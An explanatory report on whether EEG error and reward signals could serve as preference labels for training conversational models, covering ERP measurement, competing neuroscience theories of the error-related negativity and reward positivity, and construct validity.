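# Error and reward signals in EEG as preference labels for conversational models: what they measure and where they fail

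## What are these brain signals, and how could they become preference labels?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person makes a mistake, reads an odd word or learns the result of a bet, the EEG changes within a fraction of a second, and psychologists have catalogued these changes since the 1960s. Some researchers now propose using them to train conversational models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language. Developers of these models depend on preference labels, which record that one answer is better than another, or that an answer is good or bad. People now supply most of these labels by rating answers. Under the proposal, a person would only read the answer, and a decoder (a classifier that turns a stretch of EEG into a label such as "error" or "satisfied") would supply the rating. But a brain response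 to an answer may reflect agreement with it, or only surprise, effort or arousal, and a model trained on the labels will learn whichever of these the labels track.

### What the electrodes record

Each electrode measures a voltage, in microvolts (µV, or millionths of a volt), relative to a reference electrode elsewhere on the head. A single nerve cell's signal is far too weak to detect. According to *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, a measurable signal takes tens of thousands of pyramidal neurons acting in synchrony. These cells stand side by side in the cortex, perpendicular to its surface, so their small currents add up instead of cancelling. EEG can time brain activity to within milliseconds but can locate it only roughly. The electrodes also pick up voltages from other sources, such as eyeblinks, which typically produce more than 200 µV at the front of the head,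 many times the size of any response discussed below.

An event-related potential (ERP) is the part of the EEG that follows an event at a fixed delay. To find one, a researcher marks the moment of the event, cuts out the stretch of recording around the mark, repeats the event many times, lines up the stretches on their marks and averages them. Let x be the voltage recorded on trial k, at a time t after the event:

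x_k(t) = s(t) + n_k(t)

Here s is the response to the event, which is the same on every trial, and n is everything else, which varies between trials. Averaging N trials leaves s unchanged and, if the noise is uncorrelated across trials, reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√N. Surgical teams rely on the same rule when monitoring a patient's nerves during an operation, and the position statement *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring* suggests starting with about 300 trials per average.

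Suppose the true response is 5 µV and the noise on a single trial has a standard deviation of 10 µV. A single trial will have the wrong sign about three times in ten. Averaging 25 trials reduces the noise to 2 µV, so the response begins to stand out. Each halving of the noise takes four times as many trials, so reaching 1 µV takes 100 trials and reaching 0.5 µV takes 400. Differences between two conditions are even harder to measure, because both averages are noisy. In *Recording Neural Reward Signals in a Naturalistic Operant Task* (2024), 21 people moved about freely and encountered holographic rewards, and their brain responses to the two kinds of outcome differed by 0.69 µV on average. At 10 µV of noise per trial, 100 trials of each outcome from one person would leave an uncertainty of about 1.4 µV, about twice that difference.

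The method works only if the researcher knows when the event began. If the recorded times are off by varying amounts, the peaks no longer line up and averaging blurs them. In a laboratory task, the computer logs when it shows a picture or registers a key press. A written answer has no such single moment, because people read it word by word at their own pace, skipping some words and rereading some lines. An eye tracker can record when the reader reaches each word, but not when the reader decides that the answer is wrong.

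Averaging over repeated trials can't improve the label for a particular answer, because a person can read that answer for the first time only once. A decoder therefore has to work from a single trial. It recovers some of the missing information by combining many electrodes and time points, but the noise in these measurements is correlated, so the gain is smaller than from the same number of independent trials.

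### The main components

Psychologists give names to the deflections that recur across experiments. Five of them matter here.

| Component | Event that evokes it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity (ERN) | The person's own mistaken response | Within about 100 ms of the response |
| Reward positivity | The display of an outcome; more positive for good outcomes than for bad | About 250 to 350 ms after the display |
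| N400 | A word, especially one that fits poorly with what came before | About 400 ms after the word |
| P300 | A rare or task-relevant event | Peak often near 350 ms, but anywhere from 250 to 700 ms |
| Late positive potential | An emotionally intense picture or word | From roughly 400 ms, often for several hundred ms more |

Researchers usually evoke an ERN by making people respond quickly. In the flanker task, a string such as HHSHH flashes on a screen and the participant presses the key for the middle letter. The surrounding letters make the wrong key more tempting, and when the participant presses it, a sharp negative deflection appears at the front and centre of the scalp. *Neuroscience from the comfort of your home* (2022) found a negative deflection about 50 ms after errors even though participants fitted their own wireless headsets.

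The ERN is measured from the moment of the person's own response. Someone reading a model's answer has made no response, so any mistake is the model's, and the reader's EEG response to it is not an ERN in the strict sense. Engineers use a wider term, error-related potential (ErrP), for any EEG response to an error, including an error made by a machine the person is watching. Because both terms contain the word "error", it is easy to apply findings about the ERN to readers, for whom they may not hold.

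Reward positivity is closer to a reader's situation, because it follows something the person is shown. In the standard task, a simple gamble, the participant picks one of two options and then sees a win or a loss. Tunison, Sylvain and colleagues (2019), in *No Money, No Problem*, ran a gambling task without payment and still found a larger positivity for wins than for losses.

Older studies described the same difference as a negative dip about 250 ms after bad feedback, which they called the feedback-related negativity (FRN). *Action or Stimulus* (2026) recounts how that interpretation changed. A statistical decomposition of the waveform found a negative component that was identical for rewards and non-rewards, and a separate positive component that occurred only for rewards and partly cancelled the dip. On this account, the difference comes from the positive component added by good feedback.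 This report uses "reward positivity" for results published under either name. Later sections discuss what produces it and whether it tracks how good an outcome is or only how unexpected it is.

The N400 is a brain response to language. Given "she stirred her coffee with a", most readers expect "spoon", and "cloud" evokes a much larger N400. It can be one of the bigger ERPs. *An ERP study on verb bias and thematic role assignment* (2025) mentions average amplitudes beyond 7 µV in experiments with ill-fitting words, but weaker effects for sentences with nothing wrong in them, which make up most of what a competent model writes. Even with clear mismatches, one trial is not enough for a dependable score. *Exploring the Utility of the Muse Headset for Capturing the N400* (2024) reports that a consumer headset needed 24 trials with related word pairs and 27 with unrelated ones to reach acceptable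 consistency.

The classic procedure for the P300 is the oddball task. The version in *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection* (2025) presents five letters in random order, each a fifth of the time. The participant presses one button for the target letter and another for the rest. The target evokes a larger P300 than the other letters, and since any of the five can serve as the target, the letter itself cannot be the cause.

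The late positive potential grows with emotional intensity, whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, so both erotic pictures and pictures of mutilated bodies evoke it. It can be hard to detect in a single person. When *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components within a “one‐picture‐per‐emotion‐category” protocol* (2024) limited its data to the first 100 trials per condition, the response differed significantly from the response to a neutral picture in only 38% of participants for the erotic image and 31% for the mutilation image. These images are about as emotionally intense as pictures get, and an unhelpful paragraph about tax law will provoke a weaker emotional reaction.

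### How preferences train a model

A conversational model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and then learns from examples of good answers. Preference learning comes after that. Two answers, A and B, to the same prompt go to a rater, who picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and lets the difference in scores set the odds:

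P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

A reward model is a second model that learns to produce these scores. It is trained on labeled pairs to minimize a penalty of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score it gives each answer. The penalty is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer higher by 1. After training on many pairs, it can score answers that no rater has seen. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the conversational model to write answers with high scores, while a second term, with weight β, keeps it close to the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement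 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Its starting point is a mathematical fact about the objective just described. If π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y for prompt x, then the best possible trained model π satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

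where Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. In the Bradley-Terry formula the two answers share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a penalty that contains only the model's own probabilities:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

Training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and β controls how close the model stays to the starting model. Both methods use the same formula whether a person clicked on the "chosen" answer or a decoder predicted the choice from voltages.

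### From electrode to label

Two recent systems show the steps in practice. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) decodes whether a person is satisfied with a generated image. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) uses readers' EEG to decode which of two movie-review sentences is more positive.

Researchers must first calibrate the decoder with ordinary labels, because nobody knows in advance what satisfaction looks like in EEG. Zhang and colleagues recorded ten healthy participants with 64 electrodes while each of them judged 130 images. On every trial, participants saw the text prompt for five seconds, then the prompt and image together for three, and chose "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". They gave a second rating immediately afterwards, and the researchers discarded trials on which the two ratings disagreed. This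 makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes the half-hearted reactions that real users will often have.

Harada and Oseki instead used an existing dataset in which 12 people read roughly 400 sentences from movie reviews. They took their labels from the sentences' sentiment categories, so the decoder learned to tell whether a sentence praised a film, not whether the reader agreed with it.

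Zhang and colleagues used a two-second window, from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude signals from the hand movement. At 1,000 samples per second from each of 64 electrodes, each trial contains 128,000 voltages. Their paper gives the ERN as an example of the error signals needed for reliable decoding. But the ERN follows a mistaken response, and this window ends before any response occurs, so the decoder must be using something else.

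Harada and Oseki had eye-tracking data, so they could divide the EEG into segments that match the time the reader's eyes spent on each word. This solves the onset problem, but readers usually rest on a word for only about a quarter of a second. The N400 to that word will often peak after the eyes have moved on, and part of it will end up in the next word's data.

The system derives features from the window, which are the numbers that go into the decoder. A researcher can choose them by hand, such as the average voltage in an interval or the strength of a rhythm at an electrode, or have a neural network learn them from the raw recording. Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches. Harada and Oseki joined 840 EEG features per word to the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in a language model. They fed the combined sequence into a version of the language model Llama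 3 that outputs a single score instead of a next word, and trained it with the same Bradley-Terry penalty that a reward model uses. Because this decoder receives the text as well as the EEG, it can produce a correct label while relying little on the brain signal.

The last step turns the decoder's output into a label. Zhang and colleagues' decoder outputs a probability of satisfaction, and they count anything at or above 0.5 as satisfied, using the same threshold for everyone. A higher threshold would let fewer poor images through but reject more good ones. They could also discard cases near 0.5, but that would leave fewer labels. Harada and Oseki need no threshold because they score two sentences and label the higher-scoring one "chosen". A difference in the third decimal place therefore produces the same label as a large difference.

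Harada and Oseki use their labeled pairs to train the model with DPO. Zhang and colleagues leave the image generator unchanged and use an "unsatisfied" label to trigger a rewritten prompt and another attempt. A third project, *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026), is closer to the usual rating session, with recordings from 21 people who compared pairs of model answers.

### The case for implicit feedback

Implicit feedback is information about a person's evaluation that comes from reactions they did not give as a rating. Interest in it is not limited to EEG. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note that users of conversational models rarely rate the answers, although internet companies have long profited from users' unprompted behavior. They collected mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 online workers who put 1,336 multi-turn questions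 to language models. A reward model given only the text predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. These reactions therefore contain information about preference that the text lacks. EEG should be judged against this result, since users already have a mouse and a webcam.

The first argument for EEG in particular is that it spares raters work. Harada and Oseki point out that to collect explicit labels, developers have to select, train and coordinate annotators and keep them attentive. Another AI model could do the rating instead, but they cite studies in which people disagreed with such judgments in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. They plan to collect explicit labels for a small set of recordings, train the decoder on it, and then label a much larger set from EEG alone.

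A decoder would save a paid rater little time, because it replaces only the final click and the rater spends most of the time reading and judging, and would still have to read. It is more useful with ordinary users who read the answer anyway but would never have clicked, since it provides a label that would otherwise be missing, provided they are willing to wear the electrodes.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more cautious economic argument. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, would add EEG to rating sessions that take place in any case, where it should raise the cost only slightly. The discomfort of the headset would be worth bearing if it allowed fewer or less detailed ratings. In one version of the proposal, the quantity that training maximizes becomes

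r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where r is the ordinary reward, B is a number derived from a brain signal related to value, and α sets its weight. A second model could predict B for answers that nobody has read with electrodes on. Donoso also suggests that signals of confidence could give more weight to the ratings a person felt sure of. In all of this the brain signal supplements the rating. The proposal is still theoretical, and some of the regions Donoso would draw on for B, such as the ventral striatum, lie deep in the brain, where scalp electrodes pick up little.

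EEG could also provide more detailed feedback than a rating of the whole answer. A thumbs-down on a 300-word answer does not show which sentence prompted it. Donoso argues that researchers could use an eye tracker alongside the EEG to match each stretch of the recording to the segment the person was reading, and a reward model could then learn from segments instead of whole answers. Harada and Oseki's word-level features show that this matching is technically feasible, although they used the features to score whole sentences.

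For people who cannot click, EEG could be useful without being cheaper or better than a click. Zhang and colleagues have in mind people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech but in many cases leaves thought and preferences intact. Even a crude yes-or-no signal could let such a person control whether a system keeps an output or tries again, and they might tolerate errors that would make the method pointless for a fluent typist. However, the participants in the experiment were healthy, and the decoder used a window of EEG counted back from a button press. A user who cannot press a button would need a different marker, such as the moment the image appears, and probably a new calibration.

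## What produces the error-related negativity and the reward positivity?

Engineers can train a decoder on a brain response without knowing what causes it, but the cause determines when the response appears and therefore which answers the decoder will label good or bad. Researchers have proposed four main theories, and their predictions differ even in simple cases. If a reader expects a poor answer and gets a good one, one theory predicts an error signal, another predicts a reward signal, and a third makes no prediction unless the reader is choosing between two responses.

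### The discovery of the ERN

Around 1990, Michael Falkenstein's group in Dortmund and William Gehring's group independently described the ERN in people making quick choices. Gehring and colleagues then reported in *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation* (1993) that the ERN was larger when participants tried to be accurate than when they put speed first. Its size therefore depends on how much the mistake matters to the person as well as on the mistake itself.

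*The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reviews other early experiments, which found that the ERN begins with the muscle activity of the wrong movement and peaks about 80 ms later. Mistakes made with the feet or eyes also evoke it. In a task with two keys for each hand, it was largest when the participant used both the wrong hand and the wrong finger. Several kinds of evidence place its source in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain face each other. In monkeys, for example, some cells in this region become active when an expected reward does not arrive.

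The first explanation of the ERN, as described in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, was that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and compares it with the command for the correct response. A mismatch would produce the ERN. This would explain how the signal can start before the person has seen or felt the result of the movement.

Two findings count against this idea. First, correct responses also evoke a small negativity, although there is no mismatch to detect. Second, in 1997 Miltner, Braun and Coles found a similar negativity in response to feedback. Their participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, and later saw whether they had been close enough. Feedback that they were wrong evoked a negative deflection about 250 ms after it appeared. The movement was over by then, so a comparison of motor commands could not have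 caused the deflection.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Holroyd and Coles proposed that the response to one's own mistake and the response to bad news have a common cause, which is the discovery that things are going worse than expected. Their theory rests on the prediction error, the central quantity in reinforcement learning:

δ = r − V

Here r is how good the outcome is and V is how good the person expected it to be. The error δ is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. It then corrects the expectation:

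V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the expectation.

Suppose a reader tries a new model, expects answers worth 4 on a ten-point scale, and keeps getting answers worth 8. With α = 0.25, the first answer gives δ = 4 and raises V to 5. The second gives δ = 3 and raises V to 5.75. By the eleventh answer, δ has fallen to about 0.2, although the reader may like that answer just as much as the first. If the reader then gets a mediocre answer worth 5 from a source with a poor reputation, for which V is 2, δ is 3. The same answer from the first model, for which V is now almost 8, would give a δ of almost −3.

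To cover events that unfold over time, reinforcement learning uses a longer formula, the temporal-difference error:

δ_t = r_(t+1) + γV_(t+1) − V_t

The subscripts mark successive moments, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With this formula, a change in what the person expects produces an error even before any reward arrives.

Holroyd and Coles drew on Wolfram Schultz and colleagues' recordings of dopamine cells deep in monkeys' brains. A monkey learned to press a lever for a reward when a green light came on. At first the cells fired in a burst when the reward arrived. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If the reward then failed to arrive, they fired less at the moment it was due. The formula gives the same pattern. The light raises V, so δ is positive. The expected reward matches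 V, so δ is zero. A missing reward leaves r at zero while V is high, so δ is negative.

In Holroyd and Coles's theory, a part of the basal ganglia called the critic keeps a running estimate of V. When events turn out worse than the estimate, dopamine cells fire less. Dopamine normally inhibits certain cells in the cingulate cortex, so a dip in dopamine releases them, and their combined activity reaches the scalp as the ERN. The cingulate cortex also uses the prediction errors to learn which of several other regions competing to control movement should be in charge. *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning* (2012) calls this an actor-critic architecture, in which the competing regions are the actors.

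The theory's distinctive prediction is that, as a person learns a task, the error signal should move from the feedback to the earliest event that reveals the outcome. Holroyd and Coles tested this with 15 people, who learned by trial and error which of two buttons to press for each of six pictures. After each press, feedback showed whether they had won or lost a cent. For two of the pictures, one button always won. For two others, wins and losses were random. For the last two, the picture determined the outcome, whichever button the participant pressed.

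When outcomes were random, only the feedback could reveal a loss, and the difference between losses and wins was 4.1 µV after the feedback and 0.4 µV after the button press. When one button always won, the press itself revealed the outcome, and the difference was 6.4 µV after the press and 1.5 µV after the feedback. This shift took place during learning, as the difference after the press exceeded the difference after the feedback by 2.1 µV in the first ten trials of a block and by 7.8 µV in the last ten. In the random condition, the difference after the feedback also depended on recent history. It was 4.3 µV when the feedback contradicted the previous result for the same picture and button, and 3.0 µV when the result repeated.

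The third condition fitted the theory less well. In a computer simulation of the theory, both signals nearly vanished once the picture revealed the outcome, but in the participants the difference after the press was still 3.1 µV at the end of a block. Correct responses also produce a small negativity. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out that the theory predicts no ERN after a correct response, so it holds only if this negativity is a separate component. The review *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (2023) reports that some studies support a role for dopamine, while others find no clear link.

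In the simulation, Holroyd and Coles calculated the ERN by multiplying the prediction error by an "eligibility trace", a short-lived record of the person's latest action. If the person has done nothing, the trace is zero and so is the ERN, however disappointing the event is. This matters for people who only read a model's answer, because they have taken no action except, perhaps, writing the question.

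### Conflict between responses

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, explain the ERN as the cingulate cortex's response to conflict, which arises when the brain prepares two incompatible responses at once. Their explanation doesn't require the brain to judge anything as better or worse.

The flanker task shows how this could produce a signal after an error. When the display is HHSHH, the outer letters activate the H response early, and the participant presses H too soon. But the brain keeps processing the display, and the middle letter begins to activate the S response while the H response is still active. Early versions of the theory measured conflict by multiplying the two activations. If H is at 0.9 and S is at 0.1 at the key press, conflict is 0.09. A moment later both may be at 0.6, which raises conflict to 0.36. Conflict then falls as S takes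 over. The peak comes just after the wrong key press, when the ERN appears.

On a correct trial, the same competition takes place before the key press, because the participant waits until S has won. The theory therefore predicts a related negativity before correct responses to confusing displays, which the other early theories gave no reason to expect. Yeung and colleagues identified this negativity with the N2, a negative deflection that follows the display, and their experiment confirmed the theory's predictions for both signals. Their simulations also showed that conflict after the response is a reliable sign of an error, so a brain could detect its mistakes without a separate mechanism for comparing its actual response with the correct one.

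If the conflict theory is right, an ERN indicates little about how good or bad anything is. A reader torn between "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" should show a lot of conflict even if the answer is quite good, while a reader who is certain that an answer is wrong should show little, because they have only one response in mind. The theory also doesn't easily explain the response to feedback in experiments like Miltner's, where participants don't have to choose anything when the feedback arrives.

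Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, raise two further objections to the conflict account. Recordings from single cells in the monkey cingulate cortex have shown little sign of conflict. When researchers changed the flanker task so that participants had to make both responses together, which removes the competition between them, brain scans showed similar activity in the same region.

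### Failed predictions of any kind

Alexander and Brown offer a different explanation, the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model. It concerns the medial prefrontal cortex, a larger area that includes the anterior cingulate. In the model, separate groups of cells represent each outcome that may follow an action, and each group is active in proportion to how likely its outcome is. When an outcome occurs, it silences its own group. Any group whose outcome fails to occur stays active, and the sum of this leftover activity is what the electrodes pick up:

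ω = Σ max(V_i − r_i, 0)

V_i is the predicted probability of outcome i, and r_i is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. Alexander and Brown call ω "negative surprise", where "negative" means only that a predicted outcome did not occur, whether it would have been good or bad.

Take a person who is right on 90% of trials and expects to be. ω is 0.9 after an error, because the predicted correct response did not occur, and 0.1 after a correct response, because the predicted error did not occur. ω looks like an error signal here only because errors are rare. If the task becomes so hard that the person errs on 70% of trials and comes to expect this, ω is larger after a correct response (0.7) than after an error (0.3).

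This reversal is the model's most distinctive prediction. Alexander and Brown obtained it in a simulation with a 70% error rate and cite experiments that agree with it. It would be hard to explain with the conflict theory or with the 2002 theory, in which only bad news can produce the signal. The model also predicts a response when a fully expected outcome arrives at the wrong time. In the simulation, delaying the feedback by 400 ms on a fifth of the trials produced this response.

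Alexander and Brown's model reproduces an unusually wide range of results, though mostly qualitatively. They fitted seven parameters to ten measurements of people's speed and accuracy, then kept those values in most later simulations. They did not fit the model to the size of the brain responses, so it can predict which of two conditions should produce the larger response but not how many microvolts to expect.

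The original version predicted the results of a person's own actions. *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (Alexander and Brown, 2014) showed that the same model can also learn to predict events that do not depend on any action. It could therefore apply to someone reading an answer, but the signal would show only that the reader had expected something else. If readers expect nonsense from a conversational model, a correct answer would evoke the signal as readily as nonsense from a model they trust.

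### A positivity to good news

The fourth theory concerns only the response to outcomes. It starts from the finding, described above, that responses to good and bad feedback differ because good feedback adds a positive component. The earlier experiments could not have revealed this, because they measured the difference between the two responses. If every outcome evokes −5 µV and a win adds 3 µV, the recordings show −5 µV for losses and −2 µV for wins. The difference would also be 3 µV if every outcome evoked −2 µV and a loss added −3 µV. Holroyd and Coles analysed differences of this kind in 2002, so their results fit either description.

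Holroyd has since changed position. *The Reward Positivity Signals a Goal Prediction Error* (Cavanagh and Holroyd, 2026) argues that the reward positivity responds only to positive prediction errors and is added to a background signal that both good and bad outcomes produce. The paper still assumes a critic that compares outcomes with expectations. But on this view the reward positivity is not the ERN with its sign reversed, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

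Unlike the 2002 version, the theory predicts that a change in expectations should alter the response to good outcomes much more than the response to bad ones, because bad outcomes do not evoke the component. Some evidence links the component to prediction errors in general. *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility* (2025) fitted a learning model to people's choices and calculated the prediction error for four types of trial. The reward positivity rose across the four types in the same order as the calculated errors. But two of the types ended in reward and two did not, so part of this order would appear in any signal that distinguishes wins from losses.

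Cavanagh and Holroyd also replace "reward" with "goal". An abstract sign of success is enough to evoke the signal, even when it brings no pleasure in itself. Neuroscience News, in *How the Brain Distinguishes Instant Treats from Long-Term Triumphs*, gives the example of a thumbs-up icon and quotes Cavanagh on the difference between the two words. Someone who chooses water over soda gives up the reward of sugar for the goal of good health. If so, a reader's signal would depend on what they are trying to do. Two students could respond differently to the same correct answer if one wants to finish an assignment and the other wants to understand the subject.

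The table applies the theories to a reader who finds out how good an answer is. Applying the 2002 theory this way means assuming that asking the question counts as an action.

| Theory | Expects good, gets good | Expects good, gets bad | Expects bad, gets good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (2002) | Little response | Large negativity | No negativity |
| Conflict monitoring | Negativity only if torn between responses | Negativity only if torn between responses | Negativity only if torn between responses |
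| Predicted response-outcome | Little response | Large negativity | Large negativity |
| Positivity to good news | Little positivity | No positivity | Large positivity |

None of the four accounts predicts a large response when a reader expects a good answer and gets one, which should happen most of the time with a competent model.

### What happens as people learn to expect success

If the reward positivity reflects a prediction error, it should fade as good outcomes become predictable and appear instead in response to the cues that predict them. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (Gao, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 73 adults. On each of 240 learning trials, participants saw a pair of symbols, chose one, and were told whether the choice was "correct" or "incorrect". In one pair, the better symbol was correct 80% of the time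 and the other 20%. In the second pair, the odds were 70% and 30%. Participants had to learn which symbols were better by trial and error. They chose the better symbol on 75% of trials in the first half and 83% in the second.

The researchers measured the voltage at the front of the head separately for good and bad feedback, rather than relying on the difference between the two. They used a 50 ms window centred 270 ms after the feedback.

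| Event | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | 3.45 µV | 1.73 µV |
| Negative feedback | 1.92 µV | 1.10 µV |
| Gap between them | 1.53 µV (p = 0.006) | 0.63 µV (p = 0.26) |
| Appearance of the symbols | −2.7 µV | −1.5 µV |

The voltage gap between positive and negative feedback was clear in the first half and not significant in the second. Most of the change came from positive feedback, where the voltage fell by 1.7 µV. For negative feedback it fell by 0.8 µV, just short of significance. The response to the symbols, which now predicted a likely success, became 1.2 µV more positive.

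Only the positivity theory predicts the shrinking gap that Gao and colleagues found. For the pair with 80% odds, if a correct outcome counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, a participant who is still guessing has V = 0.5, so the prediction errors are +0.5 and −0.5. Once the participant has learned to choose the better symbol, V is 0.8 and the errors are +0.2 and −0.8. The two errors differ by 1 in both cases, so the gap would stay the same if the brain response were proportional to δ. If only positive errors evoke a response, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Under the PRO formula, the negativity is 0.5 for either outcome at first, and later 0.2 for success and 0.8 for failure, so the gap grows from 0 to 0.6.

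They also checked whether the P300 could explain it. The P300 was larger for negative feedback, as expected for the rarer outcome, but this difference stayed at about 3 µV in both halves while the early gap shrank.

The evidence is still modest. The claim that the gap changed rests on an interaction with p = 0.039, and a nonsignificant gap of 0.63 µV does not prove that the reward positivity had disappeared. Several responses to feedback became smaller in the second half, including the P300 for both outcomes, so fatigue or habit may have contributed. The result for the symbols is harder to interpret because both pairs predicted success, leaving no unpredictive pair for comparison. Some of the change could also have come from seeing the same symbols a hundred times.

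The fast learners' results are also hard to explain. Gao and colleagues divided the participants by their accuracy in the first half. The 38 slower learners showed a gap between their responses to good and bad feedback in the first half but not in the second. The 35 faster ones, who were already choosing correctly about 90% of the time, showed no gap in either half. Gao and colleagues suggest that in this group the signal had moved to the symbols within the first few dozen trials, too early to show up in an average over half the experiment. If so, the fast learners should have had a clearly more positive response to the symbols in the first half, but their average was −2.56 µV and the slow learners' was −2.83 µV, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison of good and bad feedback within each group was also exploratory, and the groups did not differ significantly in how the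 gap changed.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward positivity reflects "wanting" (the motivation to pursue a reward) rather than "liking" (the pleasure of having it). They argue that if it measured pleasure, it should have stayed at the moment of success. This argument assumes that being correct was as pleasant after 200 trials as after 20, which the experiment did not test. They also reject the view that the reward positivity marks any striking outcome, good or bad, though other experiments test that view more directly.

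### Expectation and the worth of an answer

The results support a narrower conclusion than any of the theories, which is that the reward positivity depends on how far an outcome differs from what a person expected. Its size alone therefore does not measure the quality of an answer. A reader who has relied on an excellent model for months may show almost no response to another excellent answer, while an unexpectedly good answer from a poor model evokes a strong response. A decoder that used the size of the response as a measure of quality would rate the poor model's answer higher.

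Comparing two answers to the same question avoids part of the problem. If the reader has the same expectation V for both, the difference between the prediction errors is (r_A − V) − (r_B − V) = r_A − r_B, and V cancels out. But people read one answer first, and it changes what they expect of the second. Suppose V is 4, α is 0.25, answer A is worth 7 and answer B is worth 7.5. Reading A gives δ = 3 and raises V to 4.75, so B gives δ = 2.75. The label would favour A, although B is better. Showing the answers in random order would make this error favour each answer equally often, but each label would still be less reliable.

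If only positive prediction errors evoke the reward positivity, it cannot distinguish between two answers that are both worse than expected. A reader who expects answers worth 8 and gets one worth 7 and another worth 3 should show no reward positivity for either, despite clearly preferring the first. The problem is worst for people with high expectations, who are likely to include the regular users of a good model.

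If the EEG response shifts to earlier cues in reading as it does with symbols, a practised reader may respond to a familiar opening sentence, or even to the model's name, and show little response when the answer proves correct. A decoder applied only to the EEG at the end of the answer would then miss most of the response.

In principle, a researcher could recover the worth of an answer, r, by adding the reader's expectation, V, to the prediction error, δ, since r = δ + V. Readers could rate what they expect before each answer, but EEG was supposed to replace such ratings. The researcher could instead use the update rule to calculate V from the prediction errors decoded so far. But each prediction error is decoded from a single noisy trial, and any mistake in decoding it would carry over into the estimates for later answers.

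## What would show that a brain signal measures agreement?

A brain response that depends on a reader's expectations may still carry some information about agreement. To show that it does, a researcher needs a standard of evidence like the one psychologists developed in the 1950s for questionnaires and mental tests. Those raise the same problem, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. To apply the standard, researchers must specify what they are trying to measure, but work on EEG often treats several different things as one.

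### Four targets

Suppose a user asks a model why a program crashes, and the model attributes the crash to a function the user wrote. The user at first thinks this is wrong, but accepts it ten minutes later after checking the function. A decoder that perfectly measured the user's agreement while reading would label this correct answer as bad, even though the user endorsed it on reflection.

Preference is a comparison, so a reader can believe neither of two answers and still prefer one, or agree with every sentence in both and prefer the shorter. Satisfaction depends on what the reader wanted. Someone who learns from a model that the last train has left may agree with the answer, still endorse it the next morning, and prefer it to a vaguer one, but be dissatisfied because they wanted to catch the train.

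| Target | Question that would measure it | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement while reading | Is this statement right? | Immediately after the statement |
| Endorsement on reflection | Is this statement right? | After time to think and check |
| Preference | Which answer is better? | After both answers |
| Satisfaction | Did you get what you wanted? | After the whole answer |

RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons between answers, so they need preference labels. A reaction to one sentence can at best reveal whether the person agrees with it while reading. Turning this agreement into a preference label requires a further assumption, for example that people prefer the answer with fewer sentences they disagree with.

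Researchers often take such a step without testing it. Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder on satisfaction with single images and concluded from its success that brain activity carries information about preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes error-related potentials as correlated with "evaluative judgments" of a machine's behavior. Noticing a wrong move and judging it bad are nearly the same thing when a robot has an obvious goal, but they differ more when a person reads two acceptable answers about tax law.

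### Construct validity

A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or agreement, that researchers infer from what people do. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its users have in mind. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain when it matters. If an employer gives applicants a test with wooden blocks and the scores predict good work, the employer needs no further evidence. But someone who says that a score measures a trait has to rule out other traits that would produce the same scores.

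Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should be related to career aims, so that very weak correlation counts against the ambition explanation. Similarly, an EEG decoder's success at predicting which button a person presses is a good start, but surprise or arousal could also explain it.

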